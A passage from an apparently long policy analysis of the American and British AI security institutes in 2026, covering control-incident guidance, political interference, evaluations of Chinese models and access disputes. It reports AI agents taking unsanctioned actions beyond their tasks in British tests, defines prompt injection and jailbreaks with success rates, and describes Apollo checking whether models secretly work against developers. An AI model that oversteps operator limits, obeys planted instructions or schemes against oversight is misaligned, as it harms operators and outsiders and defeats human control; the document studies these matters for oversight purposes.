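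The White House plan is also a problem for the middle path. The British institute pays for alignment and control research through a civilian fund with no defence sponsor, whereas the White House proposed putting control research under a Pentagon agency, with the civilian center as a partner. The plan recommended this programme without a budget, so it is evidence of what the administration wanted but not of how much research anyone has done.

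### The guidance on control incidents

The center's clearest work on loss of control is the set of ten practices it published with the NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026. The practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The National Law Review, a legal news site, published a detailed account of them by a lawyer who belongs to one of the NIST consortium's task groups.

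The agencies defined an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set to define the task or to keep people in charge. A "near-miss" is an event that did not go that far but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

The word "implicit" in the American definition matters because nobody had specifically told the agents in the British tests to leave outsiders alone. Under a definition that required an explicit rule, the institute might have had no incident to report. The American definition would let investigators ask what any reasonable operator would have meant by the task.

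The agencies distinguished control incidents, in which the AI system itself causes the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which somebody attacks a computer system or its information. An event can be both, for example when an AI agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised contact with outsiders and improper use of physical machinery.

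Prompt injection falls outside the definition because somebody instructed the agent. The attacker hides commands in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Suppose an agent that reconciles a firm's accounts sends money to a stranger. If it did so because of a hidden command in an invoice, it followed an instruction from an "adversarial source", and the firm was attacked. If there was no such command and the agent moved the money to make the accounts balance, the firm has had a control incident. The loss is the same, but the firm needs to keep attackers out in the first case and restrict or replace the agent in the second.

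That distinction is useful to researchers, because a record that mixed the two would give them little information about how often agents depart from their instructions unprompted. But it will sometimes be hard to apply. In the British tests, some agents used material that another agent had left for them. Nobody had asked that agent to leave it, yet investigators might regard it as an adversarial source and conclude that the later agents had followed instructions. Their conduct would then fall outside the category, even though no human would have wanted it.

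The agencies grouped their ten practices into five phases.

| Phase | Practices | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | Give agents only the access they need, assess the risk before a run, and rehearse the response |
| Detect | 2 | Watch agents and the systems around them as they work, and protect the monitoring from interference |
| Respond | 2 | Preserve the evidence, stop the agents involved and pause similar ones |
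| Recover | 1 | Rebuild from a trusted version, and check that stronger controls would have caught the incident before resuming |
| Report | 3 | Notify affected parties and the government, and inform the public where required |

The British institute's main lapses were that its network restrictions were too loose, it did not monitor in real time, and it had not revised an old judgement of the risk. An evaluator who had followed the advice on preparation and detection would have avoided them.

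The structure comes from cybersecurity. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies drew on NIST's framework for handling cyber incidents and on the center's experience of testing frontier models. Some of the advice goes beyond that framework. For example, when an incident happens during training, the agencies advise developers to recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to spot. Those risks don't arise when restoring a hacked server, so the agencies had clearly considered how AI systems learn.

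The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review contributor expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and expects the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If so, the guidance could gain some force without an act of Congress, though courts may take years to settle the question.

The agencies also asked developers to voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to both the center and the NSA. The NSA, a military intelligence agency, would then learn directly about AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. This would give loss-of-control work a route into the defence establishment, but the route would run from companies to the NSA, and a researcher at the civilian center would have no say in what the NSA did with the reports.

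### Protection or narrowing?

There is a strong case that security language has protected work on loss of control in Britain. The institute used the words "collective security" to raise money for mathematicians and economists, it kept three teams on loss of control, and its directors were able to tell the Prime Minister that safety techniques were inadequate. Ministers might have funded all this under the institute's old name too, but there is no sign in the first round of grants that the new name did any harm.

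In the United States, treating loss of control as a security issue probably did more to keep work on it going. Once the White House had treated AI incidents as a matter for cyber response, officials had a reason to write about them and partners who knew how to respond to emergencies. That administration would have been much less likely to accept a proposal for guidance on "AI safety".

The security mandate narrowed the subject to incidents, which have a date, a system and an operator whose limits were broken. But people can also lose control gradually. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house of Parliament, uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases in which people stop exercising proper oversight, perhaps because an AI system's decisions are too fast, complex or opaque (the campaign group PauseAI quotes this definition). For example, an officer might receive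 so many recommendations from an AI system that she approves each one after two seconds. Nobody is really in charge, but the system has taken no uninstructed action, so there is nothing to report under the October guidance. Armed forces that want faster decisions are especially likely to lose control in this way.

The British agenda covers that problem. Its societal resilience programme includes "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" among the risks to track, alongside the danger of building AI into critical infrastructure. The American guidance has no counterpart, and it contains little on why agents depart from their instructions or how to train them not to. It helps a developer contain a misbehaving agent, but it leaves the research that might produce a better-behaved one to the companies and to whatever DARPA decides to fund.

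## Can the institutes contradict their own governments?

An institute that tests AI models will eventually find something its ministers would rather not hear. For example, a model the government has just bought may fail its safety tests, or a rival country's model may be better than officials have claimed. Whether staff can tell the public depends on a few arrangements that outsiders can check.

| | US center | UK institute |
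|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | No statute; one commerce secretary announced it in 2023 and another remade it in 2025 | No statute; part of a ministry, since July 2026 the Cabinet Office |
| Who picks and removes the head | The Commerce Department, with the White House intervening in April 2026 | The ministry that houses it |
| Who controls publication | White House officials, who halted model assessments in June 2026 | The institute day to day, its ministry in the last resort |
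| To whom staff report | NIST and the Commerce Department, and informally a White House office | The Cabinet Office |

Both institutes have weak formal independence. Legislatures give much more protection to watchdogs they expect to annoy ministers. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, for example, has a legal duty to publish its economic forecasts, and the finance minister needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair. Neither institute has anything similar, so their independence depends on the restraint of those in government, and American officials showed little of it in 2026.

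### Three directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the center, then called CAISI. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the center tests. He started work on a Monday and was out by Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. The Post's unnamed sources said the White House pushed him out, and that officials there were concerned he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in court with the Pentagon.

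The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department picked someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and gave no reason beyond a change of plan. The Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times is closer to the Post's account. According to that report, the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign, and some officials attributed this to the feud with Anthropic. No official has confirmed that explanation on the record, but it is the only one anybody has offered, and it fits the administration's treatment of the company that spring.

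The episode matters to safety researchers whatever the exact reason for it. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned at one of a handful of companies. If someone can lose the post because they once worked at a company the president dislikes, the center will struggle to hire the people it most needs, and those it does hire will see that their past employers can be held against them for political reasons.

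Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had a very different background. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the Energy Department, followed by three years as a vice president at the research organisation MITRE. Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after he took over. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took charge temporarily.

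Fall's resignation may have been routine. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim, and Raman had reportedly spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, suspected it was not. In a letter to Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, although he also wrote that Fall had resigned. The department has confirmed only the resignation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The evidence of political interference is much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

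Khanna expected a nominee within weeks, but in November the center still had no permanent director. Raman was running it while also running all of NIST, so the center had no leader whose main job was to defend its findings.

### What stopped and what kept appearing

The center's model assessments were halted in early June 2026, within about a week of President Trump's order on AI testing. According to the Wall Street Journal, some officials suspected that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and his allies simply wanted more say over the testing. The White House had also just published a national-security memorandum whose passage on AI threats named security officials but not the center.

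The first public objection from Congress came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd, who wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center had helped expose weaknesses in Chinese models. Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August and asked him to justify the halt by 1 September.

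The halt was narrower than these complaints suggest.

| Date in 2026 | What the center published | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model | Model assessment |
| Early June | Officials order a halt | |
| July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model | Model assessment |
| 23 July | Joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3, a Chinese model | Model assessment |
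| 16 October | Ten practices on control incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance |
| November | Draft guide to measuring uplift | Guidance |

At least two assessments appeared after the order to stop, both of Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives the market value of the model's maker as of 17 July, so someone was still working on the text more than a week after its official date. Higher-level review or ordinary editing could explain the delay.

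On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center had stopped publishing its research. That is a fair description of its model assessments since the summer, but it kept publishing guidance. The distinction matters because an assessment attaches a result to a named product, whereas guidance tells developers in general what to do and embarrasses nobody.

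All the assessments in the table, and the two best known from 2025, are of Chinese models. American models appear in them for comparison, so readers have to look there for the center's measurements of American products. For example, the report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 includes a test of a dangerous capability, building working attacks from known software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

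There are legitimate reasons for this. An American company that hands over an unreleased model expects the center to protect its secrets, while anyone can download the Chinese models. But nobody has explained why the Chinese assessments continued despite the halt, so outsiders can't tell whether it was because the findings suit the administration or because they contain no company's secrets.

### Reporting to the White House

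Only unnamed sources have said that the center's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. An informal arrangement also leaves no public order for a court or congressional committee to examine.

Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the center's findings for political ends or to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan experts in such institutions. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, was more worried about secrecy. He pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against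 Anthropic. In Toh's view, the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. His colleagues had argued in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that cuts to federal agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

There is documented interference with who leads the center and whether its results are published. This is serious even though no published evidence shows an official changing a result, because withholding a report makes it unnecessary to falsify it.

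Others told the Associated Press that moving the center closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the center had little influence where it was. When the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall reportedly received a briefing on their capabilities, and his office seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders, and the tests seem to have had little effect on it. Transformer concluded that the administration had sidelined the center without threatening its existence.

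The move might therefore make officials more likely to listen to the center's staff but leave the staff unable to speak publicly. That could be good for a researcher who wants military and intelligence officials to know what a model can do, but it is bad for one who also wants outsiders to be able to check the claim. The money has not yet appeared. The center has about $15 million this year, made up of a $10 million appropriation and part of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology.

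### The evaluations of Chinese models

The center's reports on Chinese models are the best test of whether it keeps its science separate from its government's message, because the two are easy to compare there.

On 30 September 2025 the center published an evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the staff downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on the center's own machines instead of using the company's online service.

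| Subject | Main result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an agent's material | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to obey, on average |
| Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests |
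| Cost | GPT-5 mini matched the best DeepSeek model for 35% less |
| Politically sensitive questions | DeepSeek models gave four times as many misleading answers that matched Communist Party narratives |

The hijacking and political figures also appear in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Both are ratios, which are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If American agents obeyed 1% of planted instructions, twelve times that rate would be 12%, but if they obeyed 8%, it would be 96%. The jailbreak figure is easier to interpret and worse for DeepSeek, because its filter stopped only 6% of openly malicious requests.

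Lutnick went much further. MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025) quotes him as saying that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk reported that he also presented the work as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI.

The data support part of this. DeepSeek's models did trail on almost every benchmark, and a company that let them run an email account would be taking a risk. But tests of three models from one Chinese company cannot show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. The comparison was also becoming outdated when it appeared, because the center had not tested V3.2, which DeepSeek had just released (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

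The developer Hartford made a sharper complaint in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends questions to servers in China, and running the downloaded model on one's own computer, which does not. He also noted that the evaluators had reported no malicious code, backdoors or data theft. He labeled his conclusions about NIST's motives as opinion, and his charge of deception is too strong, because the model is still vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaks when it runs at home. He is right that these weaknesses come from poor workmanship. They are not evidence of espionage, though a reader of Lutnick's statement could easily have concluded that they were.

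The staff's own documents also reflect the government's purposes. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists cost and adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. Those are concerns for a buyer or a trade official, and low adoption doesn't make a model more dangerous.

The later reports are more careful. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the Chinese model as probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anybody can download) at its release in June 2026. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step.

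To compare models tested on different tasks, the center uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On the center's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. The center then finds the American model with a similar score and uses its release date to measure the gap. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind overall. On hacking, it matched a model from February 2026, so it was four months behind.

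Outsiders cannot check all of the center's results. On a public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, a private test that the center built, they scored 42% and 61%. As with DualChem, there is a good reason to keep the questions from developers. But the gap is wider on the test that only the center can run, so a sceptic in Beijing has to trust the center. The staff did reproduce two of Z.ai's published results to rule out errors in their setup, which helps earn trust.

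The July assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had an additional safeguard because two governments carried it out. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model attacked a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The teams stress that the results are preliminary, that their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability comes from a single benchmark, and that the simulated network had no defenders. They also say that they had switched off some of the American models' safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separately published its own hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so readers can compare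 two governments' measurements of the same models.

The center has also dropped censorship from its evaluations, though the AI Action Plan asked for it. Its late 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered the subject, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on it. Khanna wanted to know why and whether the tests would return. The staff may have thought the tests were weak science, which would be a small sign of independence, or somebody above them may have told them to stop, which would be one more sign that the center lacks it.

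In these documents, the evaluators mostly limit their claims to what they measured, and the politician who announces the results exaggerates them. The center's staff did not publicly correct Lutnick in 2025, and a civil servant would have needed courage to do so.

### The bill to put the center in law

A secretary's announcement created the center, so another announcement could abolish it. U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. Closing the center would then take an act of Congress until the law expired after five years.

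The bill does less to protect the center's freedom to disagree. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so the bill would not have protected Burns. The director "may" publish evaluations but must publish standards, guidelines and best practices, which is close to the division that emerged during 2026. A company could also stop the center from publishing any information the company had supplied. The text does not make clear whether this includes the results of tests on the company's model, but a cautious lawyer would probably assume that it does.

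Other provisions would help, though the center would still have no power to regulate. The director would get a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which would give the center a formal way to reach the people who ignored it over Mythos. The secretary would have to report to Congress annually on the center's budget, its goals and its consultations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

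The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice the current appropriation. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Transformer attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that caps such increases. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 technical experts on special pay, which is low for a body with so many duties.

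The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, but it has not become law, and the center still operates on the basis that Lutnick and Trump set. If both chambers have not passed the bill by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to start again. The unanimous vote suggests that a new version could do well, though it also reflects how little the bill would require of anyone.

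Some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department, arguing that the Commerce Department exists to promote business. The Energy Department has laboratories, supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. Moving to the Defense Department would keep the center from being ignored, but its researchers could no longer claim to work outside the military.

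### The British institute and its ministers

The British institute has kept publishing. The directors' letter of November 2026 was blunt about current safety methods, but the Prime Minister asked the institute to publish it and used it to support his own policy. The letter shows that officials can tell a prime minister something alarming, but not what happens when he would prefer them to keep quiet.

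The 2025 renaming comes closer to a test. The minister Peter Kyle's account of the institute's past work on bias did not match its founding paper. An independent body might have corrected it, but Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, gave much the same account. He may well have believed it, and the disagreement was about history rather than the safety of a model.

The incident report of August 2026 suggests some independence. The institute described its own lapses in detail, with numbers, when it could have published a few lines. That took some courage and embarrassed the government that owns the institute. But the report didn't contradict any minister's public position. There is no prominent case yet of the institute publishing a finding against a decision its ministers were defending. An obvious example would be an evaluation showing that a model the armed forces had just adopted was unreliable.

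British civil servants would find it difficult to publish work that contradicts their government. Their code requires them to serve the government of the day, and they give evidence to committees of MPs on behalf of ministers. An institute scientist who thinks a minister is wrong can argue internally, raise a formal complaint or resign, whereas a university researcher can write an article.

The British institute has much more influence inside its government than the American center has. In July 2026 Transformer reported that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ had become its interim director in September 2025. Transformer also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents published with recent models, had credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American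 center with none. Findings in a company's document are harder for a minister to suppress, though the company decides what to publish.

An institute can be close to the head of government and still speak publicly. Britain's institute is closer to its prime minister than the American center is to the president, and it publishes far more. The difference is the attitude of the people at the top, so a later prime minister could copy the American halt without changing any law.

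### Two other designs

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has more legal independence than either body. Universities and a public research funder founded it in 2015, and it is a registered charity with its own trustees. A minister cannot dismiss its head or forbid its scientists to publish.

In July 2025 Kyle nevertheless wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to make defence and national security its main purpose. He suggested that this would need new leadership and that the government might review the institute's long-term funding of £100 million over five years. The institute promised to do more on defence. In September its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she would step down. Staff had also been in open conflict with management for months over job cuts and strategy, and some had complained to the charity regulator,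 so Kyle's letter was not the only cause. But the government got much of what it asked for without any legal power to order it, because it provided most of the institute's funding.

A minister could press the whole Alan Turing Institute towards defence with one letter, which suggests that a statute or a charity's charter would not be enough to secure an institute's independence. This pressure also affects researchers more directly than the renaming of the AI Security Institute did, because Turing scientists working on health or the environment had not joined a security body.

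France took a third approach. In January 2025 it created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security with no separate legal personality. It is a network of existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for business.

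The French arrangement looks the least independent of all because a security secretariat helps to set the programme from the beginning, but the secretariat does not employ the scientists. A researcher at Inria who works on an INESIA project keeps an academic employer, with colleagues and a career outside the security services, and can return to other work if a project becomes objectionable. The drawback is that the network's partners can each act separately, and nobody at its head has an institute of their own to speak for. No public dispute between INESIA and the French government has yet shown whether the researchers' protection or the network's weakness matters more.

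## Can the institutes test without the consent of companies and of Washington?

Either institute can test a model without asking anyone if the developer has published the model's files. The American center did this with DeepSeek's models, which it ran on its own machines. The developers of the best American models do not publish their files, so an evaluator needs the company's agreement. In September 2026 it emerged that the company may also want the White House's agreement.

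The institutes can test Chinese models most freely and American companies' models least freely, though British and American officials are more likely to use the American ones. An evaluator can still subscribe to a commercial model like any other customer and test it with its safeguards on. But developers no longer sell all their strongest models to the general public. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to some American organisations, and Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

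A company that can withhold its next model has some power over what an evaluator writes about the last one, even if it never makes a threat. There is no public sign that either institute has softened a finding for this reason. The British institute's incident report of August 2026 attributed 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Within weeks, Anthropic withheld the updated version from the institute, but also from every other organisation outside the United States, so retaliation is unlikely.

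### What the companies agreed to

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend and which courts normally do not enforce. The institute, by then renamed CAISI, had renegotiated them by May 2026, when it added three more companies.

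The British institute relies on similar arrangements. Google DeepMind already shared models with it, and in December 2025 the two announced a memorandum that also covered joint research and publications.

Nobody has published a minimum period for the tests, so "before release" could mean anything from an afternoon to a month. The closest figure is the 30 days in President Trump's order of June 2026, but that is a maximum and covers only the US government's access. The British government also declines to list the models its institute tests. In January 2026 an MP noted that the institute had received Google's Gemini 3 early and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models too. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public therefore learns that a model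 skipped the British tests only if somebody discloses it.

Outsiders know much more about the depth of the institutes' access than about their right to publish. Both institutes have tested models with some safeguards removed, which reveals little about how a developer trained its model. Both have also published results on American models, but outsiders do not know whether a company can veto a report.

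Testing before release also misses models that a company uses only internally. The British institute raised this in its November letter to the Prime Minister, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. Companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments risk learning late what the models can do. An agreement about releases would not help if a model escaped its operators' control while it was still in internal use.

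### How the British institute lost access

The British government was still promoting its access to unreleased models in June 2026, before that changed in September. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

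| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; Trump meets Burnham in New York |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
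| 12 October | Narayan announces that the institute is testing the latest generation of models |

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, according to a Politico report relayed in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In the report, a senior official said the government wanted to test new models first and make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

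The security argument has some force. A model that finds unknown flaws in software will find them in American systems too, and a government would reasonably want to repair those before another country's staff start using the model. That justifies a delay of days or weeks. An argument based on the companies' nationality could justify withholding their models permanently, because their nationality never changes.

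It is unclear when Washington made the request. Politico suggested that Anthropic was already following it when the company withheld Mythos 5.1, which would date the request to 1 September or earlier. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners, which is consistent with this. However, the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Washington may have made the request after those tests, or it may have finished its own review of Astra and then allowed Britain access.

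The second possibility fits the official's claim that reviewing first had been American policy "with every new frontier model". If so, Britain had always reviewed models second, and in September the wait became long enough for it to miss a launch. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, which carries Bloomberg's report, treats the request as a change of policy.

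Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is known to have missed. ITPro counted the 22 September launches as a second refusal by Anthropic, "if confirmed", but neither company had confirmed it. Infosecurity Magazine later wrote that the Trump administration had blocked all testing bodies outside the US, whereas Politico described only a request to two companies about one institute.

Even a request would have been hard for Anthropic to ignore, because earlier in the year the US government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A peer told the Lords in June that Trump had given it less than 90 minutes' warning.

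British officials disagreed about how serious the loss was. Some told the Financial Times in early September that it pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. After Politico's report, others played down the impact of the loss. De Zoete wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This careful wording would still be accurate if a company withheld other important models.

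A short gap in access to new models does limited damage. Narayan's written statement *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) cited tests by the institute in which the length of hacking tasks that the best models could dependably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would lengthen by about a fifth in the six weeks between 1 September and 12 October. In a year they would be about five times as long, and an institute that had seen no new models would know little about current ones. The latest models were improving faster than the trend, so these figures are probably too low.

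### What Britain got back

In his October announcement, Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas Politico had reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement therefore does not show that the institute could again test the models it had reportedly lost access to.

The minister's wording was also cautious. His speech said that Britain had worked with the US government and the companies to "retain" access, as though it had never lost any (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Journalists still treated the announcement as a reversal, and they were probably right in substance. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, another Bloomberg report, said that Britain could now evaluate leading models before release without the White House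 approval that US policy had required.

It is not known what Britain gave in return, and none of the accounts below mentions a concession. The Telegraph, which broke the story, attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan credited King Charles's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland with helping ministers and executives to talk. Burnham was still campaigning in November for global AI standards, which Trump had called a "globalist scheme", so if Washington wanted Britain to drop that campaign, it did not succeed.

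There may still be unannounced conditions. Washington might, for example, continue to test each model first, or ask to see British findings before the institute publishes them. The second would affect the independence of the institute's staff, so a researcher considering a job there should ask about it.

Narayan left open whether the arrangement would last, saying that countries that rely on other people's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

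### What the alliance was worth

Scientific cooperation between the British and American institutes continued only as far as American security officials allowed, despite the two governments' close security relationship. The institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and about two months later the White House was asking companies to withhold models from the British institute. The request came from the office of one of the two men whom Lutnick had invited to help run the American center.

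The alliance probably helped Britain recover access quickly. Burnham could raise the matter with Trump in person, and Narayan had people in Washington to lobby. The Telegraph described the result as preferential access, and no other country has reported a similar arrangement. Britain also had something to offer, since it has the best-funded government body of this kind and its testers find faults in American products.

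Close ties therefore got Britain a hearing, but no right to access the models. They may also have given Washington leverage by making Britain depend on access that Washington could withhold, though there is no evidence that American officials set out to use it that way. Burnham wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" on AI, but other countries may doubt its neutrality because its testers need American permission.

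A researcher who joined the British institute to stay outside the military would have been affected too, because a security office in another country influenced which models reached the institute's staff. Nobody ordered those staff to do defence work or stop publishing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the companies began to offer other forms of scrutiny. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same. On 29 September six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. As reported, it leaves each company to oversee the risks of its own systems and gives the institutes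 no new right to test them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented them as fulfilling the accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company would notice. It will test four claims:

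- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- The models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These evaluators will see more than a government tester usually does. Apollo gets training data, records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It can also question the researchers who did the work. This access helps particularly with the first claim, because someone who sees only the finished model has to guess what its training rewarded.

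The publication terms are also unusually clear. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The terms are weaker for what employees tell the evaluators, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

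The blogger welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The evaluators can use only some internal resources, depending on what each assessment needs, while employee-level access would presumably let them investigate any suspicion. The criticism is fair, though OpenAI may intend to expand access after this first phase.

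Government testing can still add things that Apollo's cannot. An institute can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and can give the same test to several companies' models, which makes the results comparable. It can also tell ministers privately about a danger that would be unwise to publish. Researchers can do all of this without working for a defence employer, but using classified knowledge does require cooperation with defence and intelligence agencies.

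The two kinds of scrutiny would work well together, because the embedded evaluators study how a company builds a model and the institutes specialise in what an enemy could do with it. But both depend on the company's consent, and a company that already has auditors on its premises may see less reason to let a government in.

### Laws that would compel access

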